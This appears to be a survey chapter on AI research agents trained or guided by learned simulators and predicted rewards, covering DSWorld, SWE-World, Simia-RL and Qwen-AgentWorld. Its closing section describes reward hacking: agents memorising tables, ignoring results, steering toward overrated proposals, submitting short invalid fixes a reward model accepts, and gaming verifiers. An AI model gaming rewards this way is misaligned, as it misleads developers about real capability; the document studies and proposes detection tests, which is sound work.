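When a laboratory has too few relevant records, the agent can run a short trial to produce some evidence. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *AI Research Preference Models*. A *Research Preference Model* chooses which of several proposed programs an agent should run in full. One version only reads the programs, while the agentic version can also run small, quick trials of them, called *pilot experiments*.

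Foster and colleagues added both versions to AIRA-dojo, a tree search that builds on the best program so far, as AIDE does. Normally, AIRA-dojo writes one new program at each step and runs it. With a preference model, it writes 15, compares them in a knockout tournament, and runs only the winner. The model that reads the programs also receives earlier programs from the search and their scores. Qwen3.6-27B both writes the programs and chooses between them, so any improvement comes from the selection.

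The system was tested on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from published machine-learning papers. The agent gets a dataset and a goal but no starting code, and has 24 hours on one H200 GPU. On each task, a score of 0 matches the worst agent's result and 1 matches the best published result. The figures are averages over ten runs per task.

| How AIRA-dojo chooses the next program | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
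|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Reading only | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Reading and pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Running all 15 and taking the best validation score | 0.748 | – |

The last row is an upper bound, because Foster and colleagues counted only the chosen program's running time towards the 24 hours. Reading alone achieved about 40% of the possible improvement over random choice, and adding pilots raised this to about 70%. Pilots slowed the search at first because they shared GPU time with the full runs.

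On a randomly chosen task, a run with either version had a 59% probability of beating a run without one. The 95% intervals begin at 50.7% and 50.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Because the two probabilities are equal, they give little support to the higher average score for pilots.

Foster and colleagues got clearer evidence from a separate test on recorded searches. They gave models 1,000 pairs of programs with the same parent and asked which program in each pair would lead to the better final result, counting later improvements. GPT-5 was right 64.7% of the time when it only read the programs. Having Claude Opus 4.8 weigh the arguments of three leading models raised accuracy to 69.4%. GPT-5 with five minutes of pilot experiments reached 78.5%, and four hours of pilots raised this only to 84.0%. However, the test excludes near-ties. The original search also spent more time improving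 programs with good early scores, so the outcomes partly reflect those scores.

### What a pilot adds to reasoning

A pilot is a short live run, so unlike a simulated log, it adds new evidence about which program is better. It can expose a crash, show how quickly a program trains, or reveal a pattern in the data that the task description leaves out.

Suppose that, judging from the code, program A has a 70% chance of beating program B, and that a pilot identifies the winner 80% of the time. If the pilot favours A, A's chance of winning rises to 90%. If it favours B, B becomes the better choice, with a 63% chance of winning. Combining the two sources picks the winner 80% of the time, compared with 70% from the code alone. If the pilot were right only 65% of the time, A would remain the better choice whatever the pilot found.

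An agent should therefore run a pilot only if the result could change its decision. Foster and colleagues have a second prompted model review the results after each pilot and either stop the process or propose the experiment most likely to settle the question. Without this review, the agent ran more pilots but learned less from them. The agent also tended to stop with much of its time unused. To counter this, Foster and colleagues told it that it had 45 minutes when it had five, which improved its choices.

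How accurately a pilot predicts the winner also depends on its design. Pilots on the full dataset were more accurate than pilots on a sample. Training for fewer epochs or replacing an ensemble with a single model usually did no harm, but accuracy fell sharply when the agent removed the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation, which creates varied copies of the training examples. Some candidates may have been better because of those features, and a pilot without them would compare different programs from the ones the agent planned to run.

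Even a faithful pilot covers only the start of training. A higher learning rate might lower the loss faster in the first five minutes but produce a worse model after three days. The risk is greater for laboratories than for AIRS-Bench agents, because five minutes is a much smaller fraction of a laboratory's experiments. Longer pilots would reduce the risk and still take far less compute than the full run.

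### From choosing experiments to training the agent

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Foster and colleagues updated their agents' weights. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same Amazon-led group, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to language-model recipes. The rewards were a Research World Model's predictions.

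Running every proposed experiment to compute its reward would have been far too expensive. Training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on a B200 GPU. With 100 updates, 32 situations per update and 8 proposals for each situation, the agent would make 25,600 proposals. Running them all would take about 1,152,000 GPU-hours, which Lin and colleagues estimate would cost more than $16 million.

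Their predictor is an unmodified language model that starts with 100 real records in its prompt. For a proposal $a$ in task $e$, the reward is based on

$$r = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\hat g(e,a)}{\tau_e},\, -c,\, c\right),$$

where $\hat g$ is the predicted gain and $\tau_e$ is the typical size of gains in that task. Dividing by $\tau_e$ keeps tasks with large gains from dominating the training, and the limit $c$ does the same for extreme predictions. Proposals that can't be implemented get the lowest reward, $-c$. Repeated proposals rank below every valid one in their group, because they would teach the researcher nothing new. A small bonus encourages the agent to try different kinds of change.

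Lin and colleagues periodically run some of the current agent's highest-rated proposals live and add the results to the predictor's prompt. Zela and colleagues had recommended similar checks for surrogates. The number of live runs depends on how often the developers check, not on how many proposals the agent makes.

They then tested the agents with live runs on tasks outside the training set. These are the results for ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

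| Agent proposing the change | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| The same, with 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on predicted rewards | 17.1 | 39.2% |

Training on predictions clearly improved the agent. Its average gain was also much higher than that of GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model. This advantage comes from the size of its gains and losses, since it won only 51.7% of their direct comparisons and more often made the model being trained worse. Lin and colleagues did not train an agent by reinforcement learning on live rewards, so the results don't show how much performance the agent lost by learning from predictions.

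The predictor needed live checks during training to stay useful. When Lin and colleagues left its records unchanged, its rankings of the agent's proposals eventually became worse than random. When they added new results from the checks to its prompt, it overestimated gains less and kept most of its ability to rank the proposals.

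## Reinforcement learning inside a simulator: DSWorld and SWE-World

Lin and colleagues trained an agent that made one proposal per attempt, so its predictor only had to supply a reward. An agent that writes and debugs a program over many steps also needs a result to read after each step. In July 2026, Yang, Liu and Liu at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) published *DSWorld*, which simulates these results for data-science code. Sun, Song and colleagues had already trained software-repair agents on simulated output and tests in *SWE-World* (2026).

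### One action, step by step

DSWorld simulates only slow actions. It executes code that counts the empty cells in a table, for example, because this takes milliseconds and a prediction might be wrong.

Suppose the agent has to predict house prices and wants to train a large collection of decision trees:

1. A rule-based program summarises the current state. The summary covers the task, statistics and sample rows from the data, the installed libraries, and earlier actions with their outputs and errors.
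2. The agent reads the summary and writes an action as code.
3. A small encoder turns the code into a list of numbers. From these numbers and the state, a *router*, itself a small neural network, predicts whether the code will finish quickly. Its training data were pieces of code paired with their running times.
4. If the router expects a quick run, DSWorld executes the code. If it expects a slow one, as here, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model predicts the result, including any error or score.
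5. If code that DSWorld is executing exceeds a time limit, the simulator predicts the result instead.

The time limit caps how much time is wasted when the router mistakenly chooses to run slow code. But nothing corrects the mistake of sending quick code to the simulator, where the agent gets a prediction even though running the code would have given the true result in little time.

Mixing real and simulated results also creates inconsistencies. Suppose the simulator predicts that the program trained its trees and saved them to a file. If the agent then lists the folder, DSWorld actually executes the command because it is quick, and the file is missing. Yang, Liu and Liu don't explain how DSWorld handles such cases.

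*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator designed around this difficulty. For each action, it predicts the output and any lasting changes, checks the changes against rules drawn from recorded traces, and stores them. If an agent deletes a file and the command prints nothing, an attempt to read the file many turns later still fails. Long and colleagues tested the simulator by replaying the agent's actions in the real environment. More of the actions remained valid than when the agent had used an ordinary prompted simulator. Those tests used text games, which are much simpler than a folder full of datasets and models.

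### Eight thousand transitions

The simulator was trained on about 8,000 *transitions*, each containing a state, an action, the real result and a written explanation of why the action produced that result. Some came from an agent working on DA-Code, a set of data-analysis tasks. For the others, the language model DeepSeek 3.2 was given a real table and asked to write code that would use a specified operation and either succeed or fail with a specified type of error. Yang, Liu and Liu ran the code and kept it only if it behaved as intended.

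This method produces many examples of failure with little compute, because operations on tables finish quickly. But the router would usually send such fast code to be executed, not simulated. The simulator's training data therefore probably includes the fewest examples of long training runs, which are the actions it has to replace. Errors that a language model inserts on purpose may also be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes.

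The simulator first learns to imitate the recorded results and explanations. Reinforcement learning then adds a reflection step, in which the simulator predicts a result, compares it with the real one and lists its errors. It predicts again with that list in its prompt, and GRPO uses both predictions to update the simulator. For example, if the code tried to average a column containing text, the first prediction might be a clean run and the second an error message. When an agent uses the simulator, there is no real result to compare with, so reflection during training helps only if it also improves the first prediction.

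GRPO improved only slightly on imitation. Averaged over six accuracy measures, the untrained model scored 0.555. Imitation raised this to 0.763, ordinary GRPO to 0.771 and GRPO with reflection to 0.781. Imitating the recorded transitions accounts for about nine-tenths of the total improvement.

### Which predictions improved

The average hides a large difference between the six measures. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

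| What the model predicts | Untrained Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek 3.2 | DSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code runs | 0.710 | 0.628 | 0.950 |
| The type of error | 0.573 | 0.403 | 0.922 |
| The output, judged by similar meaning | 0.508 | 0.420 | 0.871 |
| The output, judged by matching keywords | 0.193 | 0.250 | 0.575 |
| The score | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| Which of two programs scores higher | 0.507 | 0.539 | 0.518 |

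Yang, Liu and Liu report that DSWorld beats the strongest language model they tested, o4-mini, by 35.6% on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from the first four rows.

Accuracy on scores is 1 minus the root-mean-square error, so DSWorld's typical error is 0.144, compared with 0.160 for the untrained model. An error of 0.144 is large when scores lie between 0 and 1. If the simulator predicts 0.80, the real score could easily be 0.70 or 0.90, while two competing programs may differ by only 0.01.

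The last row uses 471 pairs from the ranking corpus by Zheng and colleagues. With that many pairs, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, so DSWorld's 51.8% is indistinguishable from guessing. The task can be learned, since ForeCritic chose correctly in 71.5% of pairs of new programs after training on the same corpus.

The high figures need caution too, because Yang, Liu and Liu created the 540 test cases behind the first five rows with the same procedure as the training examples, though from different datasets. A keyword match of 0.575 also means that the average predicted output lacked more than two-fifths of the important words and numbers, and an output can resemble the real one in meaning but still give the wrong accuracy figure.

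### Ten updates, then a live test

To test DSWorld as a training environment, Yang, Liu and Liu used Qwen3-8B as the agent too. The agent ran in ReAct, a simple program in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. They trained three versions of the agent, each for ten updates on 105 tasks from MLE-Dojo. One received real results, one received DSWorld's predictions, and one received predictions from DeepSeek 3.2, which had no special training.

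Each version then attempted each of 21 MLE-bench tasks three times with live runs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages of these 63 attempts. The score reflects average leaderboard position on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Source of results in training | Medals | Attempts above the median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 3 | 5 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | No training | 5 | 5 | 16.5 |
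| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek 3.2 | 1 | 4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | DSWorld | 6 | 7 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Real execution | 7 | 8 | 18.1 |

Training on DSWorld achieved 90% of the improvement in score from real execution. In the similar comparison by Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, the corresponding figure was about 71% for the 4-billion-parameter agent trained with predicted rewards alone. But the DSWorld scores varied by about two points between the three runs, so a large loss from using the simulator is unlikely, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed.

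On DA-Code, the agent scored 0.200 without training, 0.232 after training on DSWorld and 0.231 after training on real execution. This agrees with the first result, although the simulator may have had an advantage because some of its training transitions came from DA-Code.

Yang, Liu and Liu specify how they rewarded the simulator in its own training but not how they rewarded the agent, which is the most important missing detail. An agent rewarded for producing a valid submission would learn something quite different from one whose reward equals the predicted score.

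### What a 14-fold speed-up requires

Yang, Liu and Liu report that DSWorld made training about 14 times faster. A simulator can save only the time that execution would have taken, because the agent still has to write its code and the developers still have to update the model. If the replaced runs take up a share $f$ of the training time, then even an instant simulator is limited to

$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

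A 14-fold speed-up therefore requires $f \ge 1 - 1/14$, or about 93%, which is high compared with other measurements. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues found that execution took about 70% of GPU-hours, which limits the saving in compute to a factor of 3.3. Yang, Liu and Liu themselves cite over 86% for the search agent ML-Master, and a share of 86% would allow a factor of about 7. However, the share depends on the hardware, and a developer who can run only a few programs at once will spend much longer waiting for them.

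DSWorld's claimed speedup over real execution doesn't match the published training times, which are 335 minutes for real execution, 277 for DSWorld and 3,854 for DeepSeek 3.2. These times would make DSWorld only 1.2 times as fast as real execution. The claim would fit if the figures for real execution and DeepSeek 3.2 were swapped in the table, since 3,854 is 13.9 times 277.

The rows are probably swapped, because the text describes real execution as much slower than DSWorld. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B running inside AIDE, a search took 4,102 seconds with real execution, 806 with DeepSeek and 676 with DSWorld. DeepSeek took 1.2 times as long as DSWorld, the same ratio as 335 to 277. If the rows are swapped, one update took about 6.4 hours with real execution and 28 minutes with DSWorld.

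### Code that runs, or methods that score

DSWorld's accuracy suggests that an agent trained in it could learn how to write code that runs, but not which methods score well. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an agent makes four attempts at one task, and the reward is the predicted score, or zero for a crash.

| Program | Live score | Simulated score | Advantage, live | Advantage, simulated |
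|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crash | Crash | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.47 | +0.66 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.49 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.83 | +0.69 | +0.58 |

The simulator ranks the three working programs mostly in the wrong order, but this does little harm because, with either the simulated or the correct order, the update strongly discourages the program that crashes and encourages the other three.

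Later in training, the agent's programs no longer crash. Program A now scores 0.82 in a live run and 0.84 in the simulator. With live scores, B has an advantage of −1.18 and D has +1.52. With simulated scores, B has +1.27 and D has −0.12, so the update favours B, the worst program. Once every program runs, the score differences that GRPO magnifies are mostly simulator errors.

The agent trained on DeepSeek's predictions provides some evidence for this account. DeepSeek was about as good as DSWorld at predicting scores and slightly better at ranking programs, but much worse at recognising code that would fail. Training on its predictions made the agent worse than it was before training. Predicting failures accurately seems to have mattered more than predicting scores accurately. But DSWorld also actually runs quick actions, which may explain part of the difference.

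The near-tie with real execution also fits this explanation. Real execution gave the agent correct scores, but these helped at most slightly. In only ten updates, the agent may never have reached the stage where it rarely crashes and what it learns depends on the scores.

Training on DSWorld doubled the agent's medals from three to six. Winning a medal takes a good method, so the increase could be evidence against the account, but it could also come from the agent crashing less and submitting more of the good programs it could already write. The share of valid submissions before and after training would help separate the two effects. Zhou and colleagues published that figure for SandMLE, but Yang, Liu and Liu report only medals and leaderboard positions.

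DSWorld also worked surprisingly well inside search programs, which use scores to choose which candidates to build on. With DeepSeek 3.2 writing the candidate programs, simulated results raised AIDE's medals from six to eight in 63 attempts and lowered ML-Master's from 16 to 14. The searches ran three to four times faster. Because the simulator ranks programs at chance level yet changed each medal count by only two, these searches probably owe most of their success to finding a program that works at all. Ko and colleagues similarly found with MLE-World that removing broken candidates helped far more than ranking the others.

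### SWE-World: simulating the tests as well

Sun and colleagues applied the same idea to repairing bugs in software projects. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project, edits the code and submits a fix. The fix succeeds if it passes a set of tests, some of which failed before because of the bug and some of which already passed.

These tests usually finish in seconds, so a simulator saves little execution time. Setup takes more work because each project needs its own Docker image, a package containing the exact libraries it requires. Building thousands of images is difficult, storing them takes a lot of space, and many projects never build successfully. SWE-World avoids this work but needs GPUs to run the language models it uses instead.

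The system has three parts. A sandbox actually carries out file operations, so the agent always works with the true contents of files. When the agent runs a program, a *transition model* predicts the printed output, error messages and exit code. When the agent submits its fix, a *reward model* predicts a test report and then gives a reward of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.

Both models receive the correct fix and another language model's analysis of the bug. The reward model also receives the test code. The agent sees none of this. Having the correct fix makes prediction much easier, because a model can compare the agent's change with it. In machine-learning research, nobody has the best program for a new problem in advance, so SWE-World's accuracy is an optimistic guide to what a research simulator could achieve.

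Sun and colleagues trained both models on real Docker runs by two strong agents, using about 26,000 examples for the transition model and 21,000 for the reward model. They kept both failed and successful runs, and used equal numbers of each kind of example for the reward model. A larger language model wrote the reasoning for each example. They gave it the true result but instructed it to reason forward from the code as if the result were unknown.

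### How accurate are the two models?

Sun and colleagues tested the transition model by giving the same agent, MiniMax-M2.1, different sources of feedback as it worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 Python projects. They checked every final solution by actually running the tests.

| Source of feedback during the repair | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
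| Real execution in Docker | 68.4% |
| 72-billion-parameter transition model | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 56.2% |
| 32-billion-parameter transition model | 55.2% |

Even with the correct fix in its input, the best simulator lowered the agent's score by 8.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning was barely better than prompting a strong model. The reinforcement learning runs used the 32-billion-parameter version, which had the lowest score.

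The 32-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the real tests on 75.4% of fixes. It accepted 77.0% of the correct fixes, and 77.9% of the fixes it accepted were correct. These rates imply that it accepted about 27% of the incorrect fixes. Rad and colleagues' $J$ is therefore about 0.77 − 0.27 = 0.50, well above the level at which random errors would stop the agent from improving.

A weak agent gets a worse signal from the same reward model. Suppose an agent repairs a quarter of the bugs and the reward model's error rates stay the same. Out of 100 fixes, the reward model accepts about 19 of the 25 correct ones and 20 of the 75 incorrect ones, so about half of the rewards go to fixes that don't work.

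Written reasoning helped the reward model much more than the transition model. With 4,000 training examples, it raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%, but raised the resolve rate with the transition model only from 55.2% to 56.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover from a slightly wrong error message, whereas one misread test turns a reward of 0 into 1. When they trained an agent with a reward model that didn't reason, the agent soon learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the model accepted.

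### Training the agent without Docker

Sun and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate strong agents repairing bugs inside SWE-World, using 5,700 attempts that the reward model accepted. Because SWE-World is a simulator, they could include projects that are hard to build, and they collected 16,550 new tasks from 3,763 projects to do so. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using 32 tasks per update, four rollouts per task and up to 150 turns per rollout. The agent received only half the reward if it stopped without submitting.

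The next table compares the result with agents that other groups trained on real execution.

| Agent | Training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None | 6.2% |
| SWE-World-32B | Imitation, simulated | 52.0% |
| SWE-World-32B | Imitation and reinforcement learning, simulated | 55.0% |
| DeepSWE-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, Docker | 42.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | Imitation, Docker | 52.6% |
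| FrogBoss-32B | Imitation and reinforcement learning, Docker | 54.6% |

Sun and colleagues describe their agents as significantly better than those trained on real execution, including FrogBoss. Their lead over FrogBoss is 0.4 percentage points, or two of the 500 issues. The agents also differ in their training data and in the programs they run in, so the comparison is weak evidence about the simulator.

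In a separate experiment that changed only the environment, Sun and colleagues used the same strong agents to collect 5,700 attempts in SWE-World and another 5,700 in Docker, then trained one model on each set. The model trained on SWE-World attempts resolved 52.2% of the issues and the one trained on Docker attempts resolved 51.4%, so the simulated attempts were about as useful for imitation as the Docker ones. This is a lenient test of the simulator, because a strong agent can often write a good fix despite some wrong feedback, and the trained model copies only the agent's reasoning and actions.

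Reinforcement learning depends more directly on the simulator's accuracy. It raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's score by 3.0 percentage points and a 4-billion-parameter agent's by 4.4, from 25.6% to 30.0%. These gains are modest, and they don't show how much training in a real environment would have added. Sun and colleagues could have measured that, since all the tasks in this stage came from datasets that already have Docker environments, but they don't report doing so.

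The highest published figure, 68.2%, comes from having the agent attempt each issue eight times and submitting the fix that the reward model rates highest. It shouldn't count as a measure of the agent's ability to repair new bugs, because the reward model's input, as Sun and colleagues define it, includes the correct fix and the test code, which someone with an unsolved bug doesn't have. The transition model, which provided the feedback during those attempts, also had the correct fix.

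### A simulator without access to the environment

DSWorld and SWE-World both learned from real runs. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. Their method, Simia-RL, prompts o4-mini to act as the environment. The prompt describes the available tools and the format of their responses, and includes one example of a completed task and everything the agent has done so far. At the end, o4-mini judges whether the agent succeeded and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

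The experiment used OfficeBench, a set of office tasks such as sending emails and editing calendars. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, had already learned from simulated examples. It then trained on tasks that use one application and was finally tested on tasks that use two or three.

| Reinforcement learning environment | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Real | 60.8% | 28.6% |
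| Simulated by o4-mini | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Training in the simulator produced better results than training in the environment it imitated. The published percentages suggest that each test has only about 50 tasks, so the lead is two or three tasks per test and may be due to chance. On a customer-service benchmark, simulated training raised the same model's score by 2.7 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 1.7, with no real environment for comparison.

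Li, Inan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the lead. When the agent failed to schedule a meeting, the real environment returned a short, fixed error message. The simulator returned a message explaining that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct the time and earn the reward. A simulator can therefore help an agent by giving more informative feedback than the real environment. A simulator of training runs could similarly identify the faulty line after a crash.

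o4-mini can infer from a calendar tool's description that two meetings at noon will clash, but it can't infer from a program whether the validation accuracy will be 0.84 or 0.88, because that depends on patterns in data it hasn't analysed. The harm from using DeepSeek as a simulator in the DSWorld experiment suggests that prompting alone is too unreliable for simulating machine-learning code, at least with a 2025 model.

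### What AI laboratories have disclosed

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the most detailed account of simulated execution published by a large AI laboratory. The team trained two simulators, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on more than 10 million recorded interactions, some of which were produced while developing other models. The simulators cover seven kinds of environment, including command lines, software projects, web search and phone apps. Machine-learning research isn't one of the seven, but in one published example, a simulator predicts that a Python script will run out of memory while preparing its data.

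On the team's own benchmark, another language model scores each prediction out of 100 against the real output. The larger simulator averaged 58.7, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It reached 68.5 on software projects but only 37.8 on web search, where it has to predict facts from pages it can't read. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities the benchmark measures, and DSWorld had similar difficulty with scores.

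The Qwen team also used the larger simulator to train an agent for everyday computer work, such as sorting email and managing files, in 4,000 practice environments generated from a small number of real examples. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one live benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. Training a model specifically to simulate made a clear difference, as it had for DSWorld.

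The team says it uses simulation for control rather than to lower cost. Developers can instruct the simulator to return incomplete results or occasional errors, so the agent practises situations that a real environment rarely produces. A search agent trained this way reached 50.3% in a live test, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a real search engine. For machine-learning agents, developers could similarly simulate a full disk or a corrupted data file, neither of which requires the simulator to predict a score.

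These results come from research experiments, so they don't establish how Alibaba trained the models it sells. Other companies have taken part in similar work. Simia-RL came partly from Microsoft, and Amazon led the study by Lin and colleagues. Outside developers can also use the smaller Qwen simulator, which works with standard open-source software for running language models, according to Qwen's model card.

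## Whether agents learn to exploit the substitute

Training in DSWorld improved the agent in live tests, but it lasted only ten updates, which gave the agent little time to find the simulator's mistakes. Longer training can reinforce three shortcuts that raise the reward without improving the agent's judgment about experiments. The agent can memorise which entries of a fixed table score well, ignore its results and rely on habits from earlier training, or steer towards programs that a predictor overrates. A good default also earns reward in live runs, so relying on habit isn't strictly exploitation, but an agent that ignores its results can't learn from a surprising one.

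### Memorising the table

If a learning rate of 0.003 performs best in nearly every experiment in a training table, the agent can earn almost the full reward by choosing 0.003 immediately and writing a plausible reason for it. Its reasoning would look the same as that of an agent that had worked out the answer.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates the two cases in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains, labels some of them as eastbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." A list of the eastbound trains' names doesn't explain the labels, but a program that only checks the labels accepts it too. The test therefore renames all the trains and checks the same answer again. The rule still gives the right labels, while the list fails because its names no longer exist.

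Developers could test an agent trained on a table in a similar way. If a program divides every weight update by three, a learning rate of 0.009 has the effect that 0.003 had before. Developers can multiply all the learning rates by three, both in the table and in any earlier results in the prompt, and tell the agent about the division. An agent that works from the evidence will move to 0.009, while one that has memorised the best value will stay near 0.003. The stored scores are still correct, so the test needs no live runs.

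### Choosing by habit

An agent may rely on habit even with a table it has never seen. Suppose it tests learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 and gets accuracies of 90.8%, 91.6% and 91.2%. Trying 0.005 next would be sensible. To check whether the agent used the results, developers can repeat the episode with the accuracies reordered so that 0.001 appears best and 0.01 worst. If the agent still tries 0.005, the results did not influence its choice.

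In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran this kind of test with prompted language models that chose genetics and chemistry experiments. Randomly shuffling the outcomes did not change the agents' performance. Classical methods, which do depend on the outcomes, consistently did better.

Later evidence is mixed and mostly comes from outside machine learning. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a system that keeps a written list of hypotheses about an experiment and revises it as results arrive. Shuffling the results used for those revisions lowered the final score by 0.0275 on average, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 0.085 to a gain of 0.023. The comparison had only six random seeds, and other parts of the system still used the true results. *SlowLab* (2026) is a benchmark of year-long experiments that an agent can't undo. It measures how much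 each language model improves on the settings that model recommended before seeing any results. No method benefited from the extra measurements available during the season. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) treats how language models revise their initial beliefs as an open question.

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) counts an agent as passing a shuffling test only if its selections change when the results are shuffled. An agent could meet this standard by reacting arbitrarily to any new number. A stricter test would also require true results to lead to better final experiments than shuffled ones.

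Reinforcement learning can strengthen an agent's habit of choosing a standard configuration if that configuration scores close to the best on most training tasks. An agent that uses its experiment results then gets hardly more reward than one that ignores them, so training does little to teach it to use them. This risk is realistic, because Rodrigues and colleagues found that a default configuration accounted for most of their language-model tuner's early lead.

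### Steering towards overestimates

A predictor can be right on average and still overrate the candidate the agent chooses. Suppose an agent proposes 16 changes to a training recipe. The true gains and the predictor's errors are independent of each other, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

Each prediction is the sum of a gain and an error, so the predictions have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, which puts the highest prediction at about 2.50. Gains and errors contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of a high prediction is error:

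$$E[g \mid \hat g] = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2}\,\hat g = \frac{1}{2} \times 2.50 = 1.25.$$

Here $g$ is the true gain, $\hat g$ the predicted gain, and $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviations of the gains and errors. The agent gets half the predicted gain. Using the predictor is still worthwhile, since a random choice would average zero and a perfect one 1.77. The predictor is not especially poor, since it orders 75% of pairs correctly by the formula that Lee and colleagues use to relate correlation to pairwise accuracy.

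If the agent instead chooses from 1,000 candidates, the highest prediction averages 4.58 and that candidate's true gain averages 2.29. Both the overestimate and the true gain are larger. With errors of this kind, searching more candidates never lowers the average true gain of the one chosen.

Training can make this worse. In the calculation above, the proposals always come from the same distribution and the errors affect them at random. During training, each update makes overrated kinds of proposal more common.

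In an invented example, the agent makes three kinds of change. Ordinary changes have a true and predicted gain of 0. Good changes have a true and predicted gain of 1. Overrated changes have a predicted gain of 2 but a true gain of −1. The untrained agent proposes these kinds 89%, 10% and 1% of the time, respectively. Each update doubles a kind's share for every point of predicted gain, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

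| Updates | Share of overrated changes | Average predicted gain | Average true gain | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.33 | −0.19 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 85% | 1.83 | −0.72 | 2.55 |

The predicted gain rises throughout, while the true gain peaks after two updates and then becomes a loss. A set of 16 proposals from the untrained agent would include an overrated change only 15% of the time, so tests on that agent's proposals could easily miss the problem.

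Game-playing agents have also learned to exploit a substitute for the real environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller inside a learned model of the shooting game Doom. The controller found movements that made incoming fireballs disappear in the model but not in the real game.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) reports a more complete failure in a battle game with ten heroes. An agent trained only in a learned model of the game could play the real game, but further training in the model cut its real win rate to nearly zero within a few updates, at every learning rate tried. Measurements inside the model meanwhile showed steady progress. The agent was learning to stop fighting, which was visible in its kills and deaths in the real game but not in any of the measurements inside the model.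 The original model was well calibrated on its training games but predicted 1.79 times the real number of tower falls in the agent's own games.

Developers can detect steering by running a random sample of the agent's current proposals at several points in training and comparing the average predicted and live scores. The sample has to be random because the highest-rated proposals are overestimated even before training, by 1.25 in the calculation with 16 candidates. If the random sample's overestimate grows from one check to the next, that is a sign that the agent is moving towards the predictor's errors.

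### A theorem about imperfect simulators

In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University examine whether a sufficiently good simulator could prevent this. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as the one a trained agent follows. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in reality, and $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ the total it earns in the simulator, with later rewards counting for less in both. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

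$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi') > J_{\text{sim}}(\pi).$$

A simulator meets this definition if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not any agent ever finds that pair.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains at least one policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in the order of their real rewards or gives them all the same value. At each policy, the proof compares the direction of adjustment that raises the real reward fastest with the one that raises the simulated reward fastest. If these directions differ, some other small adjustment raises the simulated reward but lowers the real one, so the simulator ranks the worse policy higher. To rule this out, the directions must agree throughout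 the region. The reward totals are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies, and the two rankings are then identical.

The result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best reward, so considering only good policies doesn't help. With a finite set of policies, exploitation isn't inevitable, but nobody knows a simple condition that rules it out.

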